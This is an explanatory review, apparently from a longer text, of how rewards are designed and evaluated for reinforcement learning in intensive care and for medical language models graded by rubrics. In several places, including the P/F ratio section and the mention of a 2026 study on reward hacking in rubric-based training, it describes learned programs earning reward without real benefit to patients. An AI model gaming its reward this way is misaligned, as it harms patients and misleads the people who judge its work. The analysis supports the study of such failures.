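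Correcting the signs would leave a deeper problem, since inspired oxygen is both one of the program's actions and the denominator of the ratio. Suppose a patient breathing 45% oxygen has an arterial oxygen pressure of 90 mmHg, for a P/F ratio of 200. The program lowers the oxygen to 30%, and the pressure falls to 75 mmHg. The ratio rises 25%, to 250, although the patient's blood carries less oxygen and the lungs have not changed. Karbing, Kjærgaard and colleagues (2007), in *Variation in the PaO2/FiO2 ratio with FiO2*, studied this dependence in 93 patients, after earlier theoretical work had predicted it. The program can therefore collect or avoid points without any change in the illness.

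### Judging a policy under weights it was not trained on

Roggeveen and colleagues trained models with six weights (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8) instead of trying to find the one correct weight. They then used off-policy evaluation to score each promising policy under the other five weights, a method they call cross off-policy evaluation. They reasoned that a robust policy should do well even when the priorities shift.

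The researchers trained 69,120 models with different network designs and training settings. Each model produced two policies, one free to choose any action and one that could change the ventilator settings only gradually, for a total of 138,240. In the first evaluation, 17,182 policies (12%) performed well. When the researchers changed the weight used for scoring, 7,547 of those (44%) did poorly.

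Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that the failed policies may have overfitted or may not generalise. Some may simply have been optimised for the goal defined by their weight. In the example of treatments A and B, a policy that chooses B scores higher than one that chooses A with a weight of 8 and lower with a weight of 0.25, and both scores are correct. In either case, a developer who trained and evaluated with a single weight would have had no warning about these 7,547 policies.

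The six evaluations are a weaker test of the 9,635 policies that passed than their number might suggest, because all six use the same patients, the same final reward and the same points for P/F and dead space. If the P/F rule rewards the wrong thing, it does so at every weight. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires each part of the reward to be clinically desirable by itself, and that nobody has established the best P/F targets. The ARDS Network trial gives a specific reason to doubt the P/F rule, because the larger breaths improved early oxygenation but led to more deaths.

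In one of the researchers' own examples, a model's policies ranked in the top tenth, with only positive results in both rounds, yet the model rated PEEP of 10 to 14 with 80–100% oxygen far below every other combination of settings. The researchers found this bias by looking at the Q-values of each action, since the scores did not show it, and they say it could rule the model out for clinical use.

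The gradual policies follow a limit that Roggeveen and colleagues compare to the king's move in chess. The program may recommend moving PEEP or oxygen only one step up or down from the current setting. The limit also restricts when the program may recommend stopping ventilation, but if the patient is off the ventilator, it may recommend any setting. This protects unstable patients from sudden changes and keeps the recommendations close to treatments in the records. However, the program can't recommend a large increase for a patient who suddenly gets worse, and the researchers accept that clinicians will sometimes make better decisions as a result. The same trained model produced both policies, so the limit applied only to the recommendations, and the Q-values may still include the value of large changes that the limit forbids.

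Roggeveen and colleagues also propose that doctors and patients choose the weighting together, for example between survival and quality of life. With ordinary training, each weighting requires its own policy. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, tested programs that take the weighting as an input, so that a clinician could adjust it without retraining. They scored the programs at 11 weightings of two goals, survival and a shorter stay. They conclude that the best adjustable program is more flexible than programs trained for equal weights.

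Their results give that conclusion little support. With all the weight on survival, one method of off-policy evaluation scored the adjustable program at 0.913, with a confidence interval 0.62 wide, and a fixed program at 0.883. A second method scored the adjustable program at 0.529 and a different fixed program at 0.574. Even if the adjustable program worked well, someone at the bedside would still have to choose the weight, and would need to know what raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 means for the patient.

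### Limiting the weights to an admissible set

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez use past records to narrow the choice. Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of several features, such as a penalty for reintubation, and puts the weights through two tests:

1. The designer proposes a set of weights, *w*, and the program learns the best policy for them.
2. For each feature, the researchers estimate the discounted total that a patient would accumulate under this policy. They do this by giving more influence to records in which clinicians acted as the policy would have. The list of totals is called μ, and the value of the policy is the weighted sum *w*·μ. The same calculation for clinicians gives *w*·μ_b.
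3. The *consistency* test compares the two values. Neither may exceed the other by more than a factor Δ_c:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c} \le \frac{w\cdot\mu_b}{w\cdot\mu} \le \Delta_c$$

4. The *evaluability* test requires the lower confidence limit of the policy's value to be at least (1 − Δ_e) times the estimate.
5. If the weights fail either test, an algorithm searches for the nearest weights that pass both. It repeats the search with small random changes and averages the results.

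The ventilator experiment used Δ_c = 1.8 and Δ_e = 0.4. If clinicians' treatment has a value of 10, the learned policy's value must be between 5.6 and 18. If the policy's value is estimated at 15, the lower limit of that estimate must be at least 9.

For this experiment, Prasad and colleagues used 6,883 admissions of patients who survived ventilation and left hospital. Each hour, the program decides only whether the patient should be on the ventilator. They replaced the long formula of the 2017 weaning reward with three penalties: for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for reintubation, and for abnormal measurements while off the ventilator. The printed formula for the first penalty doesn't match this description, because it rewards ventilation before 48 hours and has no effect afterwards. The table shows what each starting reward penalised, the nearest admissible weights for the three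 penalties, in the order above, and the change in effective sample size, which is roughly the number of records the estimate of the policy's value is based on.

| Starting reward penalises | Nearest admissible weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | from 8 to 14 |
| Reintubation only | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 | from 304 to 352 |
| Abnormal measurements only | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 | from 32 to 37 |
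| All three equally | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | from 16 to 33 |

The method works best in the first row, where a designer who thought only about long ventilation would get a reward that also penalises reintubation and patient instability. The effective sample size rises in every row, but 14 records from a test set of 3,883 admissions are still far too few to judge a treatment policy.

In the third row, the weight for the reintubation penalty is negative, so this "admissible" reward gives the program points when a patient needs the tube again. Weights can pass both tests without making clinical sense, so a clinician still has to review them.

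A simulation of HIV treatment offers a better check because the researchers knew the true reward. Starting from weights of equal size, the method changed the weight on the amount of virus from −0.33 to −0.11 (true value −0.1) and the weight on white blood cells from 0.33 to 0.57 (true value 0.5). The weight on the drugs' side effects hardly moved and ended at −0.32, although the true value is printed as +0.4.

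The method assumes that past treatment was reasonable, so it can carry existing habits into the new reward. Prasad and colleagues write that clinicians tend to keep patients on ventilators too long. In their results, the admissible weights clustered where the reward favours long ventilation, which they interpret as a sign of that bias. A designer can learn from this result, but a designer who then uses the nearest admissible reward makes the bias part of the goal. Similarly, if clinicians followed a protocol with a 50% oxygen limit, the consistency test could reject a reward whose policy obtained much better results without the limit.

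The tests also depend on the designer's choice of features and both thresholds, which the records don't determine. The consistency test needs positive values, and in one example Prasad and colleagues ensured this by adding a constant, which makes the test easier to pass. Values of 2 and 6 differ by a factor of 3, but adding 14 to each reduces that factor to 1.25. In a 2019 preprint with other thresholds and somewhat different formulas, Prasad and colleagues found that the admissible weights for the same 6,883 admissions clustered at a large penalty for unstable patients off the ventilator, not at a reward for long ventilation.

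### Using sub-goals only to discard treatments

In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) propose a two-phase method that keeps the sub-goals out of the final choice of treatment. They reason that measurements such as lactate may be too imprecise to identify the best treatment but good enough to identify poor ones.

In the first phase, the program learns a separate Q-value for each reward, including the one for survival. For each state, it then draws random weightings of these rewards, at least three times as many as there are actions. For each weighting, it picks an action, usually one with a high weighted total. It keeps every action picked at least once and discards the rest. A setting called β controls how strict this pruning is.

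In the second phase, the program starts again and learns from survival alone, but it can choose only from the actions it kept. This restriction works like a mask that the program built from the sub-goals.

The earlier example could also include a treatment C, with a 70% chance of survival and 1 day in range. C is worse than A and B on both measures, so no weighting makes it the best choice, and the first phase will probably discard it. A is best under some weightings and B under others, so both remain. The second phase compares them on survival and chooses A, and the designer never has to decide how many points a day in range is worth.

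Shirali and colleagues first tested the method on a sepsis simulator in which the program can give antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. The patient is discharged when all vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies when three or more are abnormal. The final reward is +100 for discharge and −100 for death, but the researchers hid it in 90% of cases to imitate how scarce outcomes are in real records.

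With ordinary Q-learning, raising the weight on the intermediate rewards from 0.1 to 1 reduced the average return from 2 to −8, which was worse than learning from the final reward alone. On this scale, a loss of 10 points is equivalent to five more patients in 100 dying instead of going home. The pruning method's return stayed stable when the researchers changed the relative importance of the rewards in the first phase. Ordinary Q-learning did about as well with the right weight, so pruning's advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know that weight.

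The method was then applied to 20,912 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the final reward was +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not. The sub-goals were falls in the SOFA score and in lactate, each measured over one four-hour step and over two. The clinicians' treatment had a value of 51.9.

| Pruning | Actions left, out of 25 | Clinician's action still available | Estimated value |
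|---|---|---|---|
| Light (β = 20) | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate (β = 40) | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict (β = 160) | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

Without pruning, the best version of the same learning algorithm reached 35 ± 21. The ranking favours pruning, but the standard errors are so large that even the strict version isn't clearly better than the clinicians. Shirali and colleagues also checked how well the Q-values separated patients who lived from those who died, and pruning made almost no difference.

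The strict version has the highest estimated value, but in about half of the cases it discards the treatment the clinician chose. Some of those treatments were surely poor, but doctors also see things that the records leave out.

Pruning assumes that the best treatment for survival looks good under at least some of the weightings. This is doubtful for the SOFA score, since starting a vasopressor can raise it. With moderate pruning, the method mainly discarded extreme doses and combinations that Shirali and colleagues consider incoherent, such as little fluid with a high dose of vasopressor. But that combination can be right for a patient in shock who already has too much fluid.

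The designer still chooses which weightings the program is likely to draw. If a day in range were worth more than 2.5 points in nearly all of them, the first phase could discard treatment A, and the second phase would then choose B even if the records contained strong evidence that more patients survive with A.

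## Learning the reward from clinicians, notes or language models

A designer who tunes weights or prunes treatments still has to choose the sub-goals. Some researchers try to avoid that choice by deriving the reward from clinicians' past decisions, their patient notes, or a language model's medical knowledge. These methods remove some hand-set thresholds, but their formulas, scoring instructions or checklists introduce other criteria.

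### Inferring weights from past decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would make experts' decisions good ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and searches for the best policy. The inverse method could be useful in medicine because clinicians balance aims that they may find hard to express as numbers.

In a 2019 study of weaning and sedation, Yu and colleagues used this approach to infer the seven weights in the reward that Prasad and colleagues had built from a hospital's extubation guideline. They used 707 MIMIC-III admissions of patients given the sedative propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing. As in Prasad and colleagues' study, all the patients had left hospital alive.

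Yu and colleagues first tried to find reward weights that would produce a policy matching clinicians' average results on each part of the reward. The calculation did not converge. They attributed this to the length of stay and the number of intubations, which depend on many things besides good decisions, including a shortage of beds.

They then used a Bayesian method that works from single decisions. It assumes that a clinician who sees a patient in state *s* chooses action *a* with probability

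$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q_R(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q*_R(*s*, *a*) is the Q-value of the action under the best policy for a candidate reward *R*, and α sets how consistently clinicians choose the action with the highest value. The product of these probabilities over all recorded decisions measures how well *R* fits the records. The computer changes the weights in small random steps, trains a policy for each new set of weights, and tends to keep the changes that make the recorded decisions more probable.

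The weights add up to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.14 each. The method arrived at these:

| Part of the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| *C*₁: vital signs in range | 0.26 |
| *C*₂: sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| *C*₃: coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| *C*₄: each step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| *C*₅: each unmet oxygenation criterion | 0.08 |
| *C*₆: each step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
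| *C*₇: going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator, and less about the oxygenation criteria. But the policy trained with weights reflecting these priorities matched clinicians' combined decisions on ventilation and sedation in 53.9% of steps, compared with 53.5% for the policy with equal weights. If such different weights explain the decisions almost equally well, we can't tell from the records which ones clinicians had in mind.

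The conclusion is even less secure because the printed formula adds *C*₆ instead of subtracting it. As printed, the formula uses the largest inferred weight to reward ventilation, giving 0.28 points per step for a patient who stays on the ventilator and at most 0.12 for one who stays off it.

They also compared groups of test patients. The policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for patients with a single intubation and successful breathing trials, whose records they treat as expert care, and 63.4% for patients intubated more than once. Equal weights produced the same pattern, so the inferred reward probably didn't cause it. Still, a method for recovering experts' aims should ideally fit the expert records best. In the conclusion, they also claim better control of vital signs and fewer reintubations than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they don't report either outcome in the results.

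### When clinicians follow a protocol

The method changed only the weights. Limits such as 30 breaths per minute and 50% inspired oxygen stayed in the formula, so the program could reduce their influence but not find better limits.

A more flexible method could still learn a protocol's limits from clinicians who follow it. Patient A from the weaning illustration needs 55% oxygen, and extubating now is worth 3.2 points more than waiting. With α = 1, the formula gives a 4% chance that the clinician waits. If the reward includes a penalty of 5 for extubating above the 50% limit, waiting is worth 1.8 points more, and the chance rises to 86%. A decision to wait is therefore about 22 times as likely under the reward with the penalty, and a few similar decisions would be overwhelming evidence for that reward.

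The calculation doesn't show why the clinician waited. She may have seen similar patients do badly after extubation, or followed the hospital's guideline against her own judgement. In both cases the inferred reward includes the 50% limit, so a reader could mistake the hospital's rule for evidence of what doctors value.

Records from several hospitals could help separate the two explanations. If doctors wait for whatever level their own hospital's guideline requires, such as 50% at one and 40% at another, they are probably following the guideline. Yu and colleagues took their criteria from a hospital in Pennsylvania and their records from one in Boston, so the low weight on oxygenation may simply mean that doctors in Boston worked to different limits.

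### Turning discharge summaries into preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that clinicians' decisions were close to optimal. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption often fails because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary. Their method, CN-PR, instead learns the reward from the discharge summaries clinicians wrote afterwards.

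They used 25,370 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis from the MIMIC-IV database. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, read the summary for each stay and scored the patient's course:

| Score | Patient's course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid and possibly preventable collapse |
| 2 | Died after a prolonged or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with a poor outcome, such as new and lasting dependence on dialysis |
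| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The model also rated each summary's relevance from 0 to 1, based on how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. On the five-point scale, they agreed with the model almost as closely as with each other (weighted kappa of 0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on relevance was weaker, at 0.661 with the model and 0.684 with each other.

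Tan and colleagues then formed pairs of patients with different scores. A neural network gives each four-hour step a reward based on 48 items about the patient and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. It learns to give the patient with the higher score the larger total, *R*. The underlying model of preferences is

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training weights each pair by the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. For example, two patients with scores of 5 and 3 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 have a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Training also requires a larger gap between the two patients' totals when their scores differ more.

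No one has to decide how many points a fall in lactate is worth. But each patient still has only one score, so the network has to learn which of up to 18 steps contributed to it.

### Organ support and recovery from shock

Tan and colleagues trained a sepsis policy on the learned reward and compared it with policies trained on survival alone, on SOFA and lactate, and on NEWS2, an early warning score based mainly on vital signs. For each policy, they tested whether patients had worse outcomes when clinicians' doses were further from the recommended ones, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity at the start.

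One outcome was the number of days in the first week on which a patient was alive and needed no vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. Another was the time until shock resolved, meaning 12 hours without vasopressors and with a mean blood pressure of at least 65 mmHg. The table gives the change in each outcome when the difference in doses increases by one standard deviation:

| Policy | Support-free days, MIMIC-IV | Hours to end of shock, MIMIC-IV | Support-free days, Amsterdam | Hours to end of shock, Amsterdam |
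|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes (CN-PR) | −0.84 | +7.8 | −0.59 | +5.6 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | −0.52 | +4.4 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 | −0.47 | +4.2 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.5 | −0.34 | +2.5 |
| Random doses | +0.21 | −4.2 | +0.04 | −3.3 |

Patients whose treatment was closer to what the CN-PR policy recommended tended to need less organ support and to recover from shock sooner. These associations were stronger than those for the other policies. On hospital deaths, CN-PR did about as well as the policy trained on survival alone and the one trained on SOFA and lactate.

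The Amsterdam columns come from an external validation with 4,404 patients. The Dutch database lacked some measurements, so Tan and colleagues trained a second version of the reward on MIMIC-IV using only the measurements found in both databases. They applied this reward to the Dutch records without further training, but retrained the policies on those records. CN-PR still had the strongest associations with both outcomes, but its confidence intervals overlapped those of the survival-only policy.

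The row for random doses is a reason for caution about the whole comparison. In MIMIC-IV, shock ended 4.2 hours sooner for patients whose treatment was further from random doses, although a random policy contains no medical knowledge. A likely reason is that a random choice among five dose levels is on average two levels away from no treatment, but only 1.2 levels from the middle dose. Untreated patients were therefore far from the random policy, and they were often healthier.

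The same effect could favour CN-PR. Its policy recommends little treatment for less severely ill patients, so the treatment of those who received high doses differed greatly from its recommendations, and such patients tend to stay in shock longer. The outcome definitions add to the effect because a patient on a vasopressor counts as being in shock and needing organ support. Following a policy that recommends fewer vasopressors could therefore be associated with better outcomes even if it helped nobody. Tan and colleagues say their results are associations and do not establish causal effects.

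The reward itself may have a similar bias. It consistently penalised higher doses among patients with a SOFA score below 5. Tan and colleagues find this clinically plausible, but treatment can also look harmful when sicker patients receive more of it, as it did with survival rewards.

The discharge summaries contain useful information about recovery. The total learned reward correlated at 0.48 with support-free days, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the reward, the correlation fell to −0.06.

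### Criteria in the scoring instructions

CN-PR's reward has no hand-set blood pressure target, but Tan and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for scoring the summaries. Under these instructions, new dialysis that continues at discharge and a move to hospice should each strongly favour a score of 3. The same instructions apply to every patient, whatever they wanted, so a patient who chooses comfort care can receive the same score as one who wanted full recovery and left hospital dependent on dialysis.

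The instructions also rank a slow death above a sudden one, because a sudden death may have been preventable. That is a reasonable way to review past care, but using it as a reward could train a program to prolong dying.

Some of the evaluation relies on the same judgements as the reward. Tan and colleagues told the model to treat discharge home as a sign of good recovery, then tested the reward against a scale that gives discharge home the most points. The correlation of 0.59 therefore partly reflects this shared assumption. The scale also scores hospice and death as zero, while the scoring instructions place hospice above death.

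Clinicians' targets can also affect the scores through the summaries. A doctor who aims for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg may describe a patient who reaches it as stable, and the model may then give that patient a higher score. But the scoring instructions are in ordinary English, so a doctor or patient can read them and object to a particular judgement.

### Rewards written as code by a language model

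MEDR, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses a language model to write the reward function as computer code. The model first receives statistics about each measurement, including how often it is missing and how it correlates with death and with treatment. It repeatedly picks seven measurements, and the researchers keep those that appear in at least 60% of the runs and check them with clinicians. It then writes 20 candidate functions of this form:

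$$r=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)-\lambda C(a)$$

The potential, Φ, is high when the patient's measurements are close to healthy values. The reward has three parts:

- *Survival* scores how healthy each measurement looks. Despite the name, the reward doesn't include whether the patient lives or dies.
- *Confidence* gives old measurements less weight. In the printed sepsis example, a six-hour-old value counts for 37% as much as a new one.
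- *Competence* is the cost *C*(*a*), which rises with the dose. If two treatments have the same effect on the patient, the program should choose the less intensive one.

The potential also shrinks over time, halving every 48 hours in the sepsis example, to discourage unnecessarily long stays.

To select a reward function, Xu and colleagues apply all 20 to past records and calculate how strongly higher rewards correlate with better outcomes, more recent measurements, and more improvement for the doses given. They discard any function if another is at least as good on all three correlations and better on at least one. From the rest, they choose the one closest to an imaginary function with the best value on each correlation.

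Xu and colleagues' headline gains over clinicians are 77.3% for sepsis, 66.7% for ventilation and 60.3% for dialysis. They estimated these with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to records in which clinicians acted as the policy would. The percentages measure improvement in the estimated return, not reductions in deaths. In sepsis, for example, the return rose from −54.50 to −12.37, which is 77.3% of the way to zero. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward used for these scores.

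The same calculation for the best hand-built reward in each task shows how little of the gain required MEDR:

| Task | Best hand-built reward | Its gain over clinicians | MEDR's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | SOFA only | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Ventilation | Survival plus intermediate rewards | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Dialysis | Survival only | 60.1% | 60.3% |

MEDR clearly outperforms the hand-built rewards only in ventilation, because the confidence intervals overlap for sepsis and dialysis. Even in ventilation, a simpler method came close, with a gain of 63.6%, by asking a language model to divide the credit for each patient's outcome among the steps of the record.

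### A target of 75 mmHg

Xu and colleagues criticise rules such as giving +1 for a mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg, because a program could earn the points just by raising the pressure. Yet their own sepsis example scores blood pressure on a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 75, the middle of that range. A pressure of 75 scores 1, 65 scores 0.86 and 57 scores 0.61.

The curve is an improvement because it has no sharp cutoff and rewards the program mainly when the pressure moves towards the target, not for every hour it stays there. But 75 is still the target for every patient, including those whose normal pressure is much higher. Xu and colleagues describe the design as personalised because the language model receives statistics about the patient group, but those statistics don't give individual patients their own targets.

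The selection step adds more fixed criteria. Its measure of a good outcome combines survival with the share of time that a patient's SOFA score stays within 2 points of its starting value. As printed, the formula counts a drop in SOFA from 12 to 4 as a failure, although the text mentions only increases. The measure of efficient treatment uses normal ranges. Candidates therefore do well partly because they agree with SOFA and those ranges.

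Xu and colleagues also told the language model to leave out measurements that closely follow treatment, but it selected SOFA and mean blood pressure in all three tasks, including sepsis, where vasopressors directly affect both. The code would also need a human check, because the printed sepsis and dialysis functions each use an undefined variable and would not run.

### Why MEDR gives up the guarantee

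MEDR uses the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions. Xu and colleagues deliberately give up that guarantee. They argue that it is useful only if the original reward, here mortality, already defines ideal treatment, and they think mortality doesn't because survival is too unreliable a sign of good care. So they leave mortality out of the reward and use it only to select among candidates.

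That leaves no original goal for the theorem to protect. If they set the potential to zero at the end of each record, as the theorem requires, the changes in potential would add the same amount for every policy. Only the cost of treatment would differ, and the best policy would be to treat nobody. MEDR avoids this by keeping the final potential, so the return depends on the patient's last recorded condition:

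$$G=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t C(a_t)$$

In the sepsis example, with hourly steps, γ = 0.99 and a potential that halves every 48 hours, perfect measurements after 72 hours add only 0.17 to the return. Each hour on the lowest dose of vasopressor subtracts 0.0625 from the reward, so three hours at the start lower the return by 0.19. If the records with and without the drug both last 72 hours, the program would withhold it even if those three hours made the difference between the worst and best possible final condition.

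An early death can also score well. If a patient dies after 10 hours and the last measurements would give a potential of 0.3 before the reduction for time, the final term is 0.23, more than the 0.17 for perfect measurements after 72 hours. The trained policies still recommended treatment, probably in part because their learning algorithm was mostly limited to actions that clinicians took in similar situations.

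### Checklists for medical language models

For language models that answer medical questions, developers can base the reward on a rubric, a list of desirable and undesirable behaviours with points for each. The best-known collection of these rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations.

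Suppose a man asks about sudden chest pain. A rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for suggesting he wait until morning. An answer that only tells him to call an ambulance earns 10 of the 15 available points, or 67%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests a version that gives credit for avoiding undesirable behaviour. In the example, the answer would earn 18 of 23 points, or 78%. A reply that only greeted the man would score 35% instead of 0%, because it doesn't tell him to wait. The study scored a model at different stages of training with both versions. Under each, scores rose and then levelled off, but they were always higher with credit for avoidance because the model already avoided most of the penalised behaviours.

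A language model usually does the grading, since training requires far more grades than physicians could provide. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model graded its own answers during training, and its performance on HealthBench improved. Adding some grades from the stronger GPT-4.1 helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, but not the larger Qwen3-32B. A model that grades itself may miss the medical errors it made when writing the answer.

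The quality of the rubric also matters. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared training on automatically drafted rubrics with training on versions edited by doctors. Both improved the model, but the edited rubrics helped more, especially on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard-v2, a test of general usefulness. The Arena-Hard-v2 result suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy medical rubrics.

*RubricsTree* (2026) trains on a subset of HealthBench criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and responding appropriately to uncertainty. Requiring agreement makes the reward more consistent, but it excludes questions on which good doctors differ, which are often those where a patient's circumstances matter most. Elsewhere in HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for particular conversations, which can make a rubric more individual than a hospital protocol.

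Guidelines can also supply rewards for individual steps of a model's reasoning. Med-PRM, a method from 2025, checks each step against medical guidelines. This can catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. But if a patient's condition justifies departing from the guideline, a strict check could mark the right step as an error, much like the guideline penalty in the sepsis reward described earlier.

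It is hard to tell from rubric scores whether training improves care. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests them on the other 1,000. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) keeps HealthBench out of its training data, but its main measure is still "overall rubric compliance". Testing on new conversations can show that a model hasn't just memorised answers, but not that the behaviours in the rubric help patients, because the same kind of rubric provides both the reward and the test.

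The survey gives a reason not to rely on average scores. Leading models doubled their average on HealthBench within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A model could gain points on many routine questions and still fail a man with chest pain. To find out whether a higher score means better care, researchers would have to track what people do after reading the advice, such as whether those with an emergency reach hospital sooner.

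## Testing what the trained policy has learned

A reviewer needs to know whether a trained policy would help patients, and whether its advice comes from the records or from the designer's thresholds. It makes sense to start with checks that need only past records and a computer, before moving to those that need clinicians' time and, eventually, patients.

### Score the policy on the final outcome

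The reviewer should first score the policy on the final outcome alone, even if the designer trained it with intermediate rewards. In the earlier example of treatments A and B, a heavy weight on days with normal oxygen saturation gave B the higher total reward, although more patients survive with A.

Off-policy evaluation usually relies on importance sampling, which bases the score mainly on patients whose treatment matched the policy's choices. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of patient *n* as

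$$w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the learned policy chooses the treatment this patient received at step *t*, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians choose it. Most learned policies recommend only one treatment in each state, so if that differs from the treatment the patient received at even one step, the numerator is zero and the patient drops out of the calculation.

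Suppose ten patients each had two treatment decisions, and only three of them received what the policy recommends both times:

| Patient | Clinicians' probability of each choice | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 2.5 | survived (+100) |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | survived (+100) |
| 3 | 0.2 and 0.25 | 20 | died (−100) |

The basic method multiplies each outcome by its weight, adds the results and divides by ten, the number of patients. This gives −135, which is below the worst possible score of −100. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives −51. If patient 3 had survived, the variant would give +100, so whether the policy looks harmful or perfect depends on one unusual patient. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is 1.7 patients.

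Longer records make the problem worse. If clinicians have an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each decision, only about 18 in 1,000 patients will have treatment that matches it at all 18 decisions of a 72-hour record. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had nonzero weight in the evaluation of the learned policy. Those patients also had shorter records, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for patients overall. Even for a policy that always made clinicians' most common choice, only 167 patients had nonzero weight.

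In one comparison, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best. The only patients whose care matched that policy had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

Other methods fill the gaps with a model's predictions, which makes the estimates steadier but not necessarily accurate. Gottesman and colleagues used a model to estimate that their learned policy would score about 70. By their rough calculation, a policy that prevented every death would score only about 50, because discounting shrinks the final reward over an average stay. To reach 70, it would also have to cut the average stay roughly in half.

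In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) checked such predictions against results in simulated patients. They trained insulin programs on records from a diabetes simulator, then used the programs to treat other simulated patients. When they averaged the records into windows of two or four hours before training, evaluation on the same records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. None of these programs improved on the policy that had generated the records. With the original timings, the predictions were fairly accurate.

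Averaging data within time windows can make cause and effect appear reversed. If a nurse raises the insulin dose because of a high glucose reading a few minutes earlier, both events may fall in the same window, and the processed record then shows the reading as a result of the new dose. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs in real intensive care records. The simulator spaced decisions at random, so it may exaggerate the harm from averaging, but 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their data in some way.

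Some researchers avoid these estimators and plot mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. They count it in the policy's favor if mortality is lowest where the two match. Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shaped curves from policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will pass this test.

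A reviewer should ask for the effective sample size and for the scores of a random policy and a never-treat policy under the same estimator. If the estimator scores either policy above sensible care, its score for the learned policy deserves little trust. Zhao recommends using at least two different kinds of estimator and treats disagreement between them as a result in itself. Intermediate rewards can make an estimate more precise because they arrive at every step, but the added precision applies to the sub-goals, not to survival.

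A designer can also make the policy easier to evaluate. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) let their program make recommendations only in 19 kinds of situation where clinicians treated similar patients differently. The effective sample size was 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The drawback is that the policy can't depart from what clinicians do in any other situation.

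### Move the threshold and retrain

A good survival score doesn't explain why a policy recommends a treatment. To test whether a threshold in the reward determines the treatment, a reviewer can compare the policy's recommendations for patients just below and just above the threshold, then change the threshold, retrain the policy and check whether its recommendations change too.

Take a weaning program with a penalty for extubating patients who need more than 50% oxygen. The reviewer selects test patients who meet every other criterion and groups them by the oxygen they need. The designer then trains the program again with a limit of 40%, and once more with no limit. These invented figures show how often each policy might recommend extubation:

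| Oxygen needed | Limit of 50% | Limit of 40% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36–40% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| 41–45% | 61% | 20% | 61% |
| 46–50% | 58% | 18% | 56% |
| 51–55% | 17% | 15% | 51% |
| 56–60% | 14% | 12% | 45% |

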